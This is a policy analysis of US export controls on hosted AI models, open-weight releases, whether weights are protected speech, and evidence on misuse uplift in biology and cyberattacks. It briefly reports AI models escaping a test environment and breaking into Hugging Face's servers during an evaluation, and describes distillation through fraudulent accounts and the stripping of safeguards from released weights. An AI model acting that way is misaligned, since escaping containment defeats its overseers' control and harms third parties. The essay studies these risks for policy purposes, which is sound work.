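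Commerce's best reply is that a foreign lab could gain much of a hosted model's ability through distillation, without ever seeing its weights. In distillation, a developer sends another company's model huge numbers of questions and trains a new model on the answers. The Harvard essay counters with a comparison to object code, which the EAR excludes from deemed exports even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct source code from it.

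Distillation is a more practical threat than that comparison suggests. Anthropic has accused three Chinese labs of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. But this would be a much better reason to limit mass querying than to ban a foreign student from asking for help with an essay.

Rozenshtein, the law professor who doubts that weights are generally protected speech, has suggested another theory, that an individual answer might count as controlled technology if it contained information necessary to develop a controlled item, such as a weapon. That theory could support controls on a particular dangerous answer, but the June letter restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any such item.

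The Harvard essay also suggests that Anthropic could have invoked the exemption for published technology, because the public already had wide access to the models. This defence seems weak. People could use Fable 5 but could not obtain its weights, so the technology itself had not been published.

In 2025, BIS chose not to restrict hosted access to models. Its conditions for approved data-centre operators let them offer access through an API, the connection that lets other software use a hosted model. BIS would prohibit this only if it put equivalent restrictions on computers in the United States.

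On 23 June the company Legion Legaltech sued the government over the order. One of its arguments relies on a law that stops the president from using emergency economic powers to restrict "informational materials". The Harvard essay notes that this limit is not in the export-control statute that Commerce relied on, so it would matter more if the government switched to sanctions. Because the Administrative Procedure Act doesn't cover Commerce's export work, the case is likely to depend on what "export" means.

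### The partial relaxation

The government began to back down within two weeks. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that "appropriate safeguards are in place to permit certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give access to its own foreign staff or to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. Reddie reports that the approved users included major American firms and government agencies.

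By 1 July Commerce had also reversed its decision on Fable 5, allowing the model to return to general use. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that the administration had meanwhile extended restrictions to OpenAI's GPT-5.6, another hosted model.

In his letter, Lutnick waived the licence requirement for "deemed exports" of Mythos 5. A waiver is needed only if letting a foreign employee use the model is an export, so he did not concede that legal point. By easing the restrictions so quickly, the government also made it less likely that a court would have to rule on the question.

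Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the episode damaged American companies by showing foreign customers that access could end overnight. That is plausible, though they don't measure how many customers left. Their claim that a ban on foreign nationals locks most engineers at American labs out of their own models is less convincing, because it relies on the share of technical staff born abroad, which reaches 70% at the leading labs. Many people born abroad are citizens or lawful residents, and the order did not apply to them.

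### GLM-5.2

On 13 June, the day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute it with very few conditions. Z.ai advertised access without borders, on the customer's own hardware. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model based on a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Sakana, a Japanese lab, promoted its own model as free from export-control risk.

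Graylin and Rosenwasser write that "none of this was coincidence" and treat all three announcements as responses to Washington. Their evidence is the timing and the marketing. Z.ai must have been working on GLM-5.2 well before the order, because a large model takes a long time to train. It may have brought the release forward or rewritten its advertising, but it may also have kept to a date it had already chosen.

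Demand for such models was growing anyway. On OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models rose from less than 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. OpenRouter is only part of the market and probably attracts people who like to switch between models, but a single order in June could not have caused a shift that large.

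BIS had little power over the release of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai is a Chinese company and anyone could download the weights. Americans waiting for Fable 5 to return could run GLM-5.2 without permission from the US or Chinese government.

### Kimi K3 and the threat of sanctions

On 16 July another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3, then the largest open-weight model in the world. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026), a commentary that opposes restrictions on open weights, reports that even sceptical reviewers rated it "pretty much on par" with the best public models of early 2026. That gap of a few months is much smaller than the one Commerce had in mind in January 2025.

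Six days later Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of building K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable on an industrial scale. He alleged that the company had used a platform designed to avoid detection and had accessed export-controlled Nvidia servers through Thailand. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that sanctions and adding Moonshot to the Entity List were "on the table". American companies need a licence to send certain goods or technology to foreign organisations on that list.

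These accusations concerned how Moonshot made the model. Stout points out that Moonshot could have committed the alleged offences, fraudulent access to a hosted model and the use of restricted chips, without publishing any weights. But publication increased the possible consequences, because everyone who downloads K3 would also gain any ability Moonshot had taken.

Commentators disagree about whether putting a Chinese lab on the Entity List would stop American companies from using its models. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that Commerce had considered listing several Chinese labs in 2025, and describes a listing as an effective ban on American companies using their models without a licence. Stout replies that the list restricts what Americans send to a company, and does not stop them from downloading what it has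 published. Stout's reading fits the law better. A listing could still hurt Moonshot by cutting off American chips and services, and it might frighten cautious companies away from K3.

Sanctions would conflict with the exemption for informational materials that Legion Legaltech raised. Stout notes that courts relied on this exemption when they blocked parts of the government's 2020 restrictions on TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. The government has a stronger legal position when it restricts business dealings, for example by banning federal agencies from buying a product.

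### The debate over banning open weights

Kimi K3 also revived an argument about whether open-weight models are good for the industry. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser who now works for OpenAI, called them "inherently decelerationist", arguing that free models discourage investment in better ones. Stout answers that free software such as the Linux operating system has supported huge businesses, and that a ban would mostly protect a few American companies from competition. Both arguments are economic and do not depend on whether a published model could help someone carry out an attack.

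On 24 July more than 200 companies and organisations signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter hosted by Microsoft. The signatories included Nvidia, Meta, Google, OpenAI and Amazon, but not Anthropic. They conceded that weights are "beyond the original developer's control" after release and that modified versions are hard to trace, but asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions". They argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that outside researchers can find flaws in a model they can inspect.

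A recent accident supported the signatories' claim that closed models are not automatically safe. On 21 July, OpenAI had disclosed that its models escaped a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI could at least stop running those models. The signatories also wanted protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That standard is reasonable for a product that its maker can recall, but for model weights it could mean waiting until dangerous copies have spread widely.

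Many signatories also have a commercial interest in the outcome. Chip makers and cloud companies earn money when customers run free models, and software companies save money by building on them. The long list of signatories is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they had nothing to gain, although their interest doesn't make their arguments wrong.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded separately that the company had never advocated banning open-weight models. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He wanted the government to control exports of powerful chips, prevent large-scale distillation and require safety tests for sufficiently powerful models, whether open or closed. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared the industry letter and wrote that the world needs both open and closed models at the frontier.

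The two companies agree less than the headlines suggested. Amodei praised only models without dangerous capabilities, and in June he had endorsed mandatory testing before release, with government power to block unsafe models. Under such a system, officials could stop a developer from publishing a particular model's weights even if open-weight models were generally legal. Amodei also wants export controls on the kind of chips Nvidia sells.

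### The August testing framework

On 2 June, ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary government review of new models' hacking abilities. Officials finished the framework for these reviews in August but did not publish it. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* reports that, according to insiders, the framework covers only closed "state-of-the-art" models that pose a national security risk. It would therefore not apply to developers of open-weight models, including American ones.

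The White House did not explain the exclusion. Tech Brew suggests that a safety review would achieve little if users could strip out a model's safeguards afterwards. That is a good reason not to rely on safeguards, but it does not justify skipping the review, because examiners could measure what a model can do with its safeguards removed. For open weights, they would have to do this before release, while the developer could still decide not to release them.

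According to Tech Brew, competition with China is the more likely explanation. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had said the administration was "extremely interested in looking at ways to build US open source". If publishing weights could trigger a review for American companies but not for their Chinese rivals, the American companies would have another reason to keep their weights private.

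The framework was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know, among other things, which models it covers. Conner calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. If he is right, developers of closed models may feel unable to refuse an officially voluntary review, especially after what happened to Fable 5.

### Control over hosted models and published weights

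By December 2026 the federal government had shown that it could cut off access to a hosted model, while published weights remained largely outside its rules. Export law would more easily support the opposite arrangement, because handing over weights is the clearest way to export a model, and it is doubtful that letting someone query a hosted model is an export. But Commerce restricted hosted access, and the published exemption removes weights from export control once they are public.

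Anthropic is an American company and can end public access to its models by turning them off. A similar letter about published weights could make a developer remove its download page, but it would not affect existing copies.

California's frontier AI safety law, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report serious incidents, and in May, Illinois legislators passed a bill with a reporting requirement. But developers can't report incidents they don't know about, and they may never learn of those involving downloaded weights.

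The uneven treatment also gives developers a reason to release their weights. A company that fears a sudden order like the one in June could protect its customers by letting them download the model. Few companies would give away their most valuable product for that reason alone, but customers have begun to see downloading as protection. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that Palantir, an American defence contractor, urged its clients to use open-weight models so that they could "control their fate".

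There is still a case for treating the two differently. Hospitals, universities and small companies benefit from models they can run themselves, and a rule that American developers obey may send those users to Chinese models. Published models have usually been weaker than the best hosted ones, so restricting them would prevent less harm. But the judgement that their benefits "currently" outweigh their risks dates from January 2025, when no known open-weight model had crossed the rule's threshold. Only a year and a half later, Kimi K3 trailed the best hosted models by a matter of months.

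On 2 December, Dille (2026) reported in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* that the Business Software Alliance was lobbying lawmakers to keep open-weight models available, arguing that they lower costs for companies across the economy.

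## Whether publishing model weights is protected speech

If Congress required a licence to publish powerful weights, a developer would probably sue under the First Amendment. The courts have not settled whether weights are speech, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether software is. Several appeals courts, including the Third Circuit in the New Jersey gun-file case, accept that the First Amendment can cover computer code, but they disagree about when it does.

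The First Amendment limits only American governments, so it doesn't stop a platform like Hugging Face from refusing to host a model, or the Chinese government from forbidding a release.

### Weights and a CAD file under the five factors

Krause listed five factors for deciding whether the First Amendment covers a piece of code but did not apply them. They give different results for a CAD file of a pistol frame and the weights of a large language model.

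The technical form of a CAD file makes it easier to treat as expression than model weights. A designer draws the gun's frame, and anyone who opens the file in design software can see, measure and change it. Weights are billions of numbers that no person wrote. They resemble object code, the machine-readable form of a program, but they do nothing until a separate program uses them to calculate the model's answers.

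Gun files and model weights each have several uses. Defense Distributed says CAD files are useful for design, study and visualisation. Lawfare describes fine-tuning a model's weights on Stephen Sondheim's musicals so that it writes lyrics in his style. Krause asks which use a law restricts, so a university that releases a small model for study might be covered by the First Amendment when a company that releases a similar model as a product is not.

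The third factor is who communicates with whom. A CAD file can show another designer how a part fits together. Engineers who receive a developer's published weights mostly load them into a computer. The text that users read isn't the developer's message either. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* points out that ChatGPT can describe the mating behaviour of the western corn rootworm, which OpenAI's engineers almost certainly know nothing about.

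Judged by purpose, model weights have a stronger claim to protection than gun files, because people use a language model to produce language, while they mostly use the file for a printable pistol frame to make a pistol. Another essay in Lawfare argues that language models are models of "pure speech" and so have a claim to the strongest First Amendment protection. That argument is weaker for a model that designs proteins.

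A person can learn the shape and dimensions of a part from a CAD file, but can learn almost nothing by looking at raw model weights.

The best argument that a CAD file is protected speech is that people can read it, while for model weights it is that people can use them to write. A court could reasonably accept either argument and reject the other. Even if the Supreme Court hears the gun-file case and rules for the publishers, the ruling may not help AI developers much, because the petition concerns only "communicative computer code".

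### Rozenshtein's argument

Rozenshtein reads the *Bernstein* encryption case narrowly. He thinks code can be speech, but a court must still ask whether people use the particular code as they use ordinary language. He compares a few lines of Python that create a toy model with that model's weights. Someone with a basic knowledge of Python can follow the code, but even an expert can't tell what the weights mean by looking at them. People use weights mainly to make a computer run the model.

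He also borrows an example from Orin Kerr, the legal scholar whose bank-robbery example Krause used. The best way to explain a new padlock may be to hand someone the lock and let them take it apart, but that doesn't make the padlock speech. By the same reasoning, weights are not speech just because people can learn about a model by studying them.

The essay on AI safety laws reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. The Supreme Court treats conduct as communication when a person means to convey a particular message and viewers are likely to understand it, and publishing weights usually meets neither condition.

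Rozenshtein writes at one point that weights function "solely" as instructions to a machine and at another that they do so "primarily". The difference matters because Krause excluded only purely functional code. If weights have even a few expressive uses, a developer with the right facts could avoid that exclusion. Rozenshtein's title denies only a "general" right to distribute weights, which is easier to defend.

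### Research on weights

The digital-rights group CDT (2024) told the NTIA that the government might have to tailor its policies on open models to the First Amendment. In a joint comment it led with Mozilla, the group warned that export controls on weights could "unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue".

This argument works best for a researcher who alters a model's weights to test a theory and publishes the result so others can check it. That researcher is using weights to communicate with colleagues, much as cryptographers used source code in *Bernstein*. The padlock example fits this researcher less well than it fits a company whose product other people happen to study. Still, the argument supports an exemption for research more than a right to publish any model.

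A developer could also argue that weights are scientific data, like seismograph readings. Rozenshtein replies that people mainly use weights to run a model, not to describe the world. Krause was also unwilling to accept that all information is speech. The Supreme Court wrote in 2011 that creating and sharing information is speech, but Krause treated that remark as non-binding.

The claim that nobody can read weights may not stay true. The essay on AI safety laws supported it by noting that leading experts had needed months and a lot of computing power to begin to understand a medium-sized model. That was in 2024, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside models, has advanced since.

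Better interpretability tools would answer only part of Rozenshtein's argument, however. A researcher who finds where a model stores a fact has discovered a result of training that the developer may not have known about, much as a geneticist can read a genome without receiving a message from anyone. Such tools would matter more in a court that followed *Corley*, the DVD case, which protected even object code because some programmers can understand it.

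### Protest and users' own speech

Rozenshtein accepts that the First Amendment would apply if someone published model weights to protest AI regulation, but thinks the government could still enforce a suitably limited safety rule. The essay on AI safety laws compares such a rule to a ban on outdoor fires during a dry year, which is lawful even though it also stops protesters from burning effigies.

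The most persuasive reply is that limits on weights might violate the rights of people who use models to write. Rozenshtein concedes this possibility, since the government could not ban a video game just because its object code is unprotected. He answers that most people use hosted models and don't need the weights. That answer was fair in April 2024, but it is weaker since the June 2026 order against Fable 5, because anyone who wants a model that nobody else can switch off needs a copy of the weights.

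Gun-file publishers can't make a closely equivalent argument. A person who prints a pistol frame gets part of a gun, so a complaint about losing it falls mainly under the Second Amendment.

The strength of users' claims depends partly on whether a model's output is speech. Barthold (2026) argues in *AI + 1A* that most current proposals to regulate AI output would violate the First Amendment. TechFreedom's *AI Outputs Are Protected by the First Amendment* adds that the public has a right to receive that output. However, Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025) argue in *Intentionally Unintentional* that models have no intentions, so their output isn't speech and nobody has a free-speech right to receive it.

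Salib takes a position between them in a law review article, arguing that AI output is not protected speech but that the First Amendment still gives weaker protection to tools that help people speak or listen, such as loudspeakers. This seems the best approach to weights because it explains why a ban on all open-weight models would be a serious problem, while a rule against one dangerous model would leave people with many others to write with.

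### Licensing as a prior restraint

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) says model weights are probably not protected speech because they resemble object code. Yet it calls limits on open release a prior restraint on speech.

Mark and Scher can hold both views because a release involves more than weights. They think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that engineers write to train and run models, as well as the text that people produce with them. They also advise lawmakers to prepare for losing the argument about weights and to assume "a high level of First Amendment protection". They favour restricting dangerous models, so this advice is not meant to discourage regulation. But they go too far when they claim in a heading that restricting open release "would be" a prior restraint. A licence requirement would not restrain protected speech if a court found none in the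 release or its use.

Mark and Scher distinguish a licensing system from an outright ban on publication. Courts allow a ban only when publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. In 1979 a federal judge stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article said to explain how to build a hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published a letter on the subject. A ban on releasing weights could become pointless in the same way if someone leaked a copy.

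Courts are more willing to accept a licensing system if it has four safeguards. The table shows how each might work for model weights, compared with how the State Department handled gun files under ITAR.

| Safeguard | Possible rule for weights | Gun files under ITAR |
|---|---|---|
| Clear standards | A published list of dangerous abilities and tests for them | Officials could refuse a licence when they thought it "advisable" |
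| Prompt decisions | A short, fixed deadline | Nearly two years, despite a 45-day deadline |
| Court review | A quick appeal against any refusal | Courts could not review refusals |
| Burden on the government | The agency must show that the model is dangerous | The publisher had to apply and wait |

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, also considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but proposes that any system for licensing them include First Amendment protections anyway. This is sensible because the protections would take an agency some time and effort, but losing in court could be far worse. If a judge struck down the licensing system, developers could publish their weights before Congress replaced it, and no later law could recall them.

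The deadline would be the hardest safeguard to design. Thorough testing takes time, but a developer whose application sits with an agency for a year may end up with an outdated model. If developers could publish the weights automatically once the deadline passed, a slow agency might let out a dangerous model that could not be recalled. Congress could instead require the agency to ask a judge for more time and explain why.

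An agency would also need the legal authority to run such a system. Since 2022 the Supreme Court has required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides questions of major economic or political importance. Mark and Scher conclude that no existing agency has clear enough authority to restrict open releases in general. In *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) argues that the Court's rulings have left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models.

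### Intermediate and strict scrutiny

If a rule on releasing model weights restricted no protected speech, the government would need only a rational reason for it. Otherwise, the rule would have to pass a harder test. Courts usually apply intermediate scrutiny to content-neutral rules, which don't depend on the ideas or subjects someone expresses, and strict scrutiny to rules that do.

| | Intermediate scrutiny | Strict scrutiny |
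|---|---|---|
| Government's goal | Important, and unrelated to suppressing ideas | Compelling |
| Fit between rule and goal | May restrict somewhat more speech than necessary, but must leave other ways to communicate | Must closely match the danger, without covering much too much or too little |
| Weight rule with a good chance | A licence requirement for models that could help cause mass casualties | The same requirement, with strong evidence and narrowly defined abilities |
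| Weight rule likely to fail | A licence system designed to refuse everyone | A ban on every model above a certain size |

Courts are more likely to apply intermediate scrutiny to a rule about what a model can do. Krause noted that laws against distributing ransomware are not automatically unconstitutional. In 2008 an Arizona court allowed the prosecution of an engineer accused of illegally exporting nuclear reactor software, even though he argued that code is speech.

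The essay on AI safety laws applied intermediate scrutiny to a 2024 California bill that the governor later vetoed. The bill would have prevented some open releases unless the developer could reasonably rule out certain extremely hazardous abilities. The essay concluded that the bill would survive this scrutiny because preventing mass casualties is plainly an important goal. The bill would have been harder to defend if officials had rejected safety certificates without reading them or set standards that nobody could meet.

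The government can't count on a court applying the easier test, however. Examiners often evaluate a language model by asking it dangerous questions and reading its answers. If a model failed because it wrote instructions for a biological weapon, a court might decide that the rule restricted speech about a particular subject. Mark and Scher therefore advise lawmakers to prepare for strict scrutiny as well.

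They think the government could win even then. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government stop a group from teaching peaceful conflict resolution to designated terrorist organisations, without proof that those organisations were about to attack the United States. But that training would have gone directly to known terrorist groups, whereas a developer who publishes weights offers them to everyone, including hospitals and students. The government would have a stronger case if it could show that a particular model gave attackers substantial help they couldn't easily get elsewhere.

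Foreign models would make this harder to show. If Americans could legally download an equally capable Chinese model, a rule that stopped only American developers from releasing theirs would leave much of the danger in place. Congress could try to ban the Chinese model too, but American users might claim a right to receive it. The Supreme Court has protected Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda, but that precedent would help them only if a court treated the weights, or their use, as speech.

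## How much a downloadable model adds to a person's power to do harm

Whether a rule on model weights is worth having and would survive in court depends partly on how much help a released model gives attackers that they could not easily get elsewhere. Uplift is the difference between what a person could do with the model and what the same person could do with the best alternative. The marginal risk of a release depends on the uplift it gives to everyone who might misuse it, which may be close to zero for many of them.

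### The same file in Texas and Japan

An adult in Texas with a clean record can buy a better pistol at a shop than almost anything they could print. With a gun file, that person can make a gun that has no serial number or sales record, but the file hardly changes whether they can get a gun at all. In Japan, where private citizens can almost never own a handgun, the same file and a printer could give someone a gun they otherwise couldn't get, provided they can also find ammunition.

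How much a gun file adds to someone's power to do harm depends on the person as well as the place. The 14-year-old in Santa Rosa lived in a country full of guns but could not legally buy one, so a file helped him more than it would have helped an adult who could.

Location matters less for an AI model because people in most countries have similar alternatives, including search engines, textbooks, hosted models and already published open-weight models. The user's skill probably matters more, because a beginner may not notice a model's mistakes, while a specialist may notice them but need less help.

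The measured increase in risk also depends on what the model is compared with. Comparing it with an internet search shows how much AI helps, but a government deciding whether to restrict a release needs to know how much it adds to the models people can already use. If an equally capable model is already available to download, another one adds very little. But a regulator who compares each release only with the previous one could miss a large cumulative increase. Ten releases that each increased an attacker's chance of success by 10% would together multiply it by about 2.6.

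### Biology questions on a computer

By early 2025, AI models were doing better than specialists on some biology tests. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI. The model worked alone, so the score does not measure what a beginner could do with it.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 novices on eight sets of questions and computer tasks relevant to biosecurity. Some could use several hosted models, while others had only the internet without AI. The longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours. Access to the models raised accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself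 rose between threefold and fourfold.

Novices using models outscored experts working without AI on three of the four question sets that experts had answered. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the higher scores don't mean the novices had acquired an expert's knowledge. Models working alone often did better than novices using them, which suggests that some novices ignored good advice or failed to ask for it.

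The models did not help with one long virology task. Novices who had them scored 53%, while those who didn't scored 58%. Everyone had received the most important paper on the subject, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this left the models with less to add. The researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so this result is less reliable than the others.

### Work in a laboratory

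Answering questions about biology is much easier than doing laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. The participants worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their five tasks modelled parts of the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, and the staff gave no technical guidance.

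The two trials used the same kind of comparison but got very different results.

| | Zhang and colleagues | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 57 novices | 153 novices |
| Work | Biology questions and computer tasks | Five laboratory tasks over eight weeks |
| AI group | Several hosted models and the internet | Several hosted models and the internet |
| Comparison group | Internet without AI | Internet without AI |
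| Main result | Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17% | 5.2% finished the core tasks with AI, 6.6% without |

Four of the 77 people with models finished the three core laboratory tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. The difference could easily be due to chance. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted a large benefit from AI. Their median guess was that 27% of the group with models would finish, compared with 12% of the other group.

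The models may still have helped a little. Of the people with models, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with models also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models of that time may therefore have made no difference to success on such tasks or doubled it, but a fivefold increase looks unlikely.

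So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It also differed from a real attempt in ways that could bias the result in either direction. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. But participants could work only in four-hour sessions and could not study at home.

People often explain results like these with tacit knowledge, the practical skill that comes from doing something by hand. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because videos show techniques that text describes poorly. However, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the participants' conversations and found that the models had frequently given them wrong advice. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice, so the trial is a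 poor guide to current models, though only another laboratory trial could show how much the better advice helps.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that inexperience is weak protection because the simplest forms of biological misuse need only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports this, since more than half of the people without AI learned to grow cells. But about 95% of the participants failed to complete the core tasks, even with equipment and materials provided. So inexperience still seems to stop most beginners, at least within eight weeks. It does not protect against trained biologists, whom neither trial studied.

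### What publishing the weights adds

Both trials used hosted models, so their results apply to an open-weight model only if it is about as capable. The laboratory trial resembled an open release in that its models ran without their safety classifiers, which screen conversations for dangerous content. Neither trial compared a hosted model with working safeguards to a downloadable one with none. That comparison would come closest to measuring how much publishing a model adds to a person's power to do harm.

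A downloadable model would add little risk if hosted models helped attackers just as readily. In the study of computer tasks, 89.6% of the participants with models did not mention any trouble with the safeguards. Some may have had trouble without mentioning it, and the participants were answering test questions, so the figure does not show that the same models would help someone plan an attack.

The provider of a hosted model can also act after noticing a suspicious pattern of use. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic blocked scientists who had used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". It could not have blocked them if they had been using downloaded weights. Publishing weights therefore probably adds most to the power of people who are skilled enough to be dangerous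 and have good reason to avoid being watched.

### Cyberattacks with open models

The evidence on cyberattacks is more direct because attackers are already using open-weight models. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes attackers using software that lets AI agents carry out much of an intrusion themselves. Security teams originally developed such software to test their own defences. The NCSC said attackers were running it with "cheap, capable open models" or with hosted models they accessed through illegal resellers.

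The agency found nothing new in the weaknesses the attackers exploited or in the basic abilities of their tools. The agents worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run at scale. They were also noisy, which made them easier to detect, although later versions may be stealthier. The agency thought ordinary good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

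A model adds to an attacker's power if it makes an old method faster and cheaper. Someone who can try every company in a city no longer has to guess which one left a password exposed. The NCSC had predicted that, up to 2027, AI would mostly improve existing techniques, and that capable open models would probably make it easier for others to build similar tools.

Open models appeal partly because they can cost less to run. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a paper on tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, compares the cost of tasks that both an open and a closed model solved every time. At advertised prices, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and the open-weight GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In another pairing, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, so an attacker could run DeepSeek V4-Pro about 45 times for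 the cost of running Opus 4.5 once.

The open models had clear limits. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until about step 11 and then stalled. The simulation had no defenders, so a well-protected company would be harder to attack. Lawfare describes a similar pattern in an independent evaluation of Kimi 2.5, an earlier Chinese model, which did well on structured security tasks but less well at finding and exploiting new flaws.

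It is unclear how much of the rise in attacks would have happened without open-weight models. The British agency did not report how many attackers used them and how many bought illegal access to hosted models from resellers. If open models disappeared, some attackers would switch to resellers, just as some buyers of gun kits may have switched to printing. But providers could close the resellers' accounts.

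Defenders use AI too. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that developers of the Linux operating system's core fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month. The agency's chief credited AI with speeding up such work, but one of the agency's senior technical staff expects attackers to benefit more in the short term. Organisations have to install a fix before it helps them, and many are slow to do so.

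### Filtering the training data

Because users can remove the safeguards on released weights, a developer may get more lasting protection by filtering dangerous material out of the training data.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this by training several models from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on filtered data. A program flagged documents containing suspicious terms. In one version, it removed them all, about 8% of the main training documents. In another, a small AI model also reviewed the flagged documents from the last stage of training and kept those it classified as harmless. The researchers then tested the models with questions about related but fairly harmless biology.

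The filtered models did much worse on those questions but about as well as the others on unrelated subjects. After 10,000 steps of further training on the missing material, using about 300 million tokens (fragments of text), they still had not caught up with the unfiltered model. Earlier safeguards usually failed within a few hundred steps.

This is a large improvement, but 10,000 steps is not much work. The further training took about 17 hours on two advanced chips, and O'Brien and colleagues note that anyone able to run a hundred steps could probably run thousands. They think good training material would be harder to obtain. Creating the research dataset and its tests cost more than $200,000, and a truly dangerous one might require rarer expertise. But one group could pay that cost and share the retrained model.

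The filtered models could still answer questions about a scientific passage included in the prompt. An additional safeguard blocked this, but every combination of defences the researchers tried failed when the models were both trained further and given relevant information.

The researchers suggest that a model adds little in such cases because the user could read the same material without it. The virology task in which everyone received the key paper fits that view. But in the same study, people with only the internet did far worse on most of the other tests than people who also had AI. A model helps people find and understand the right passage, so a filtered model connected to a search tool could still help an attacker.

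These results may also apply less well to the most capable models. The test models had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and were weaker than other models of their size. A larger model might work out some of the missing facts from the biology it did learn. Filtering would probably be less useful against cyberattacks, because much of what an attacker needs to know is ordinary knowledge for programmers and security staff.

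### Rare disasters and expected loss

A printed gun usually threatens a few people at a time. Misuse of a capable model could cause no deaths in almost every year and an enormous number in one. One way to compare the two risks is by expected loss, which is the chance of an event multiplied by the harm it would do.

Suppose printed guns kill 20 people a year in some country. If people evade a rule on gun files so often that it prevents only a tenth of those deaths, the rule still saves two lives a year.

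The available probabilities of a biological disaster are forecasts. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people: 30 forecasters with strong records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Their median estimate was a 0.3% chance that in 2028 people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. When asked to imagine a new laboratory trial in which AI raised novices' success rate from 5% to 25%, they gave a median estimate of 0.7%.

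The increase is 0.4 percentage points. If open-weight models were responsible for a quarter of it, which is only an assumption, they would add 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a disaster each year. If a disaster killed 100,000 people, the expected loss would be 100 deaths a year. A rule that prevented a tenth of those deaths would save an average of ten lives a year, five times as many as the gun rule, though in nearly every year it would save nobody.

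| Case | Added chance of disaster per year | Expected deaths per year | Share the rule prevents | Average lives saved per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed guns | Does not apply | 20 | 10% | 2 |
| Open models, starting case | 0.1% | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Open models, same benefit as the gun rule | 0.02% | 20 | 10% | 2 |
| Open models, chance 100 times smaller | 0.001% | 1 | 10% | 0.1 |
| Open models, rule stops few serious attackers | 0.1% | 100 | 1% | 1 |

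The advantage disappears if the true chance is much lower, and the forecasters disagreed about that chance. The middle half of their answers to the original question about 2028 ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. They had also greatly overestimated how much AI would help in the laboratory trial. After learning the result, the median respondent lowered their estimate of the chance of an outbreak to 0.2%. The 0.7% figure depends on a fivefold uplift, which nobody found in that trial.

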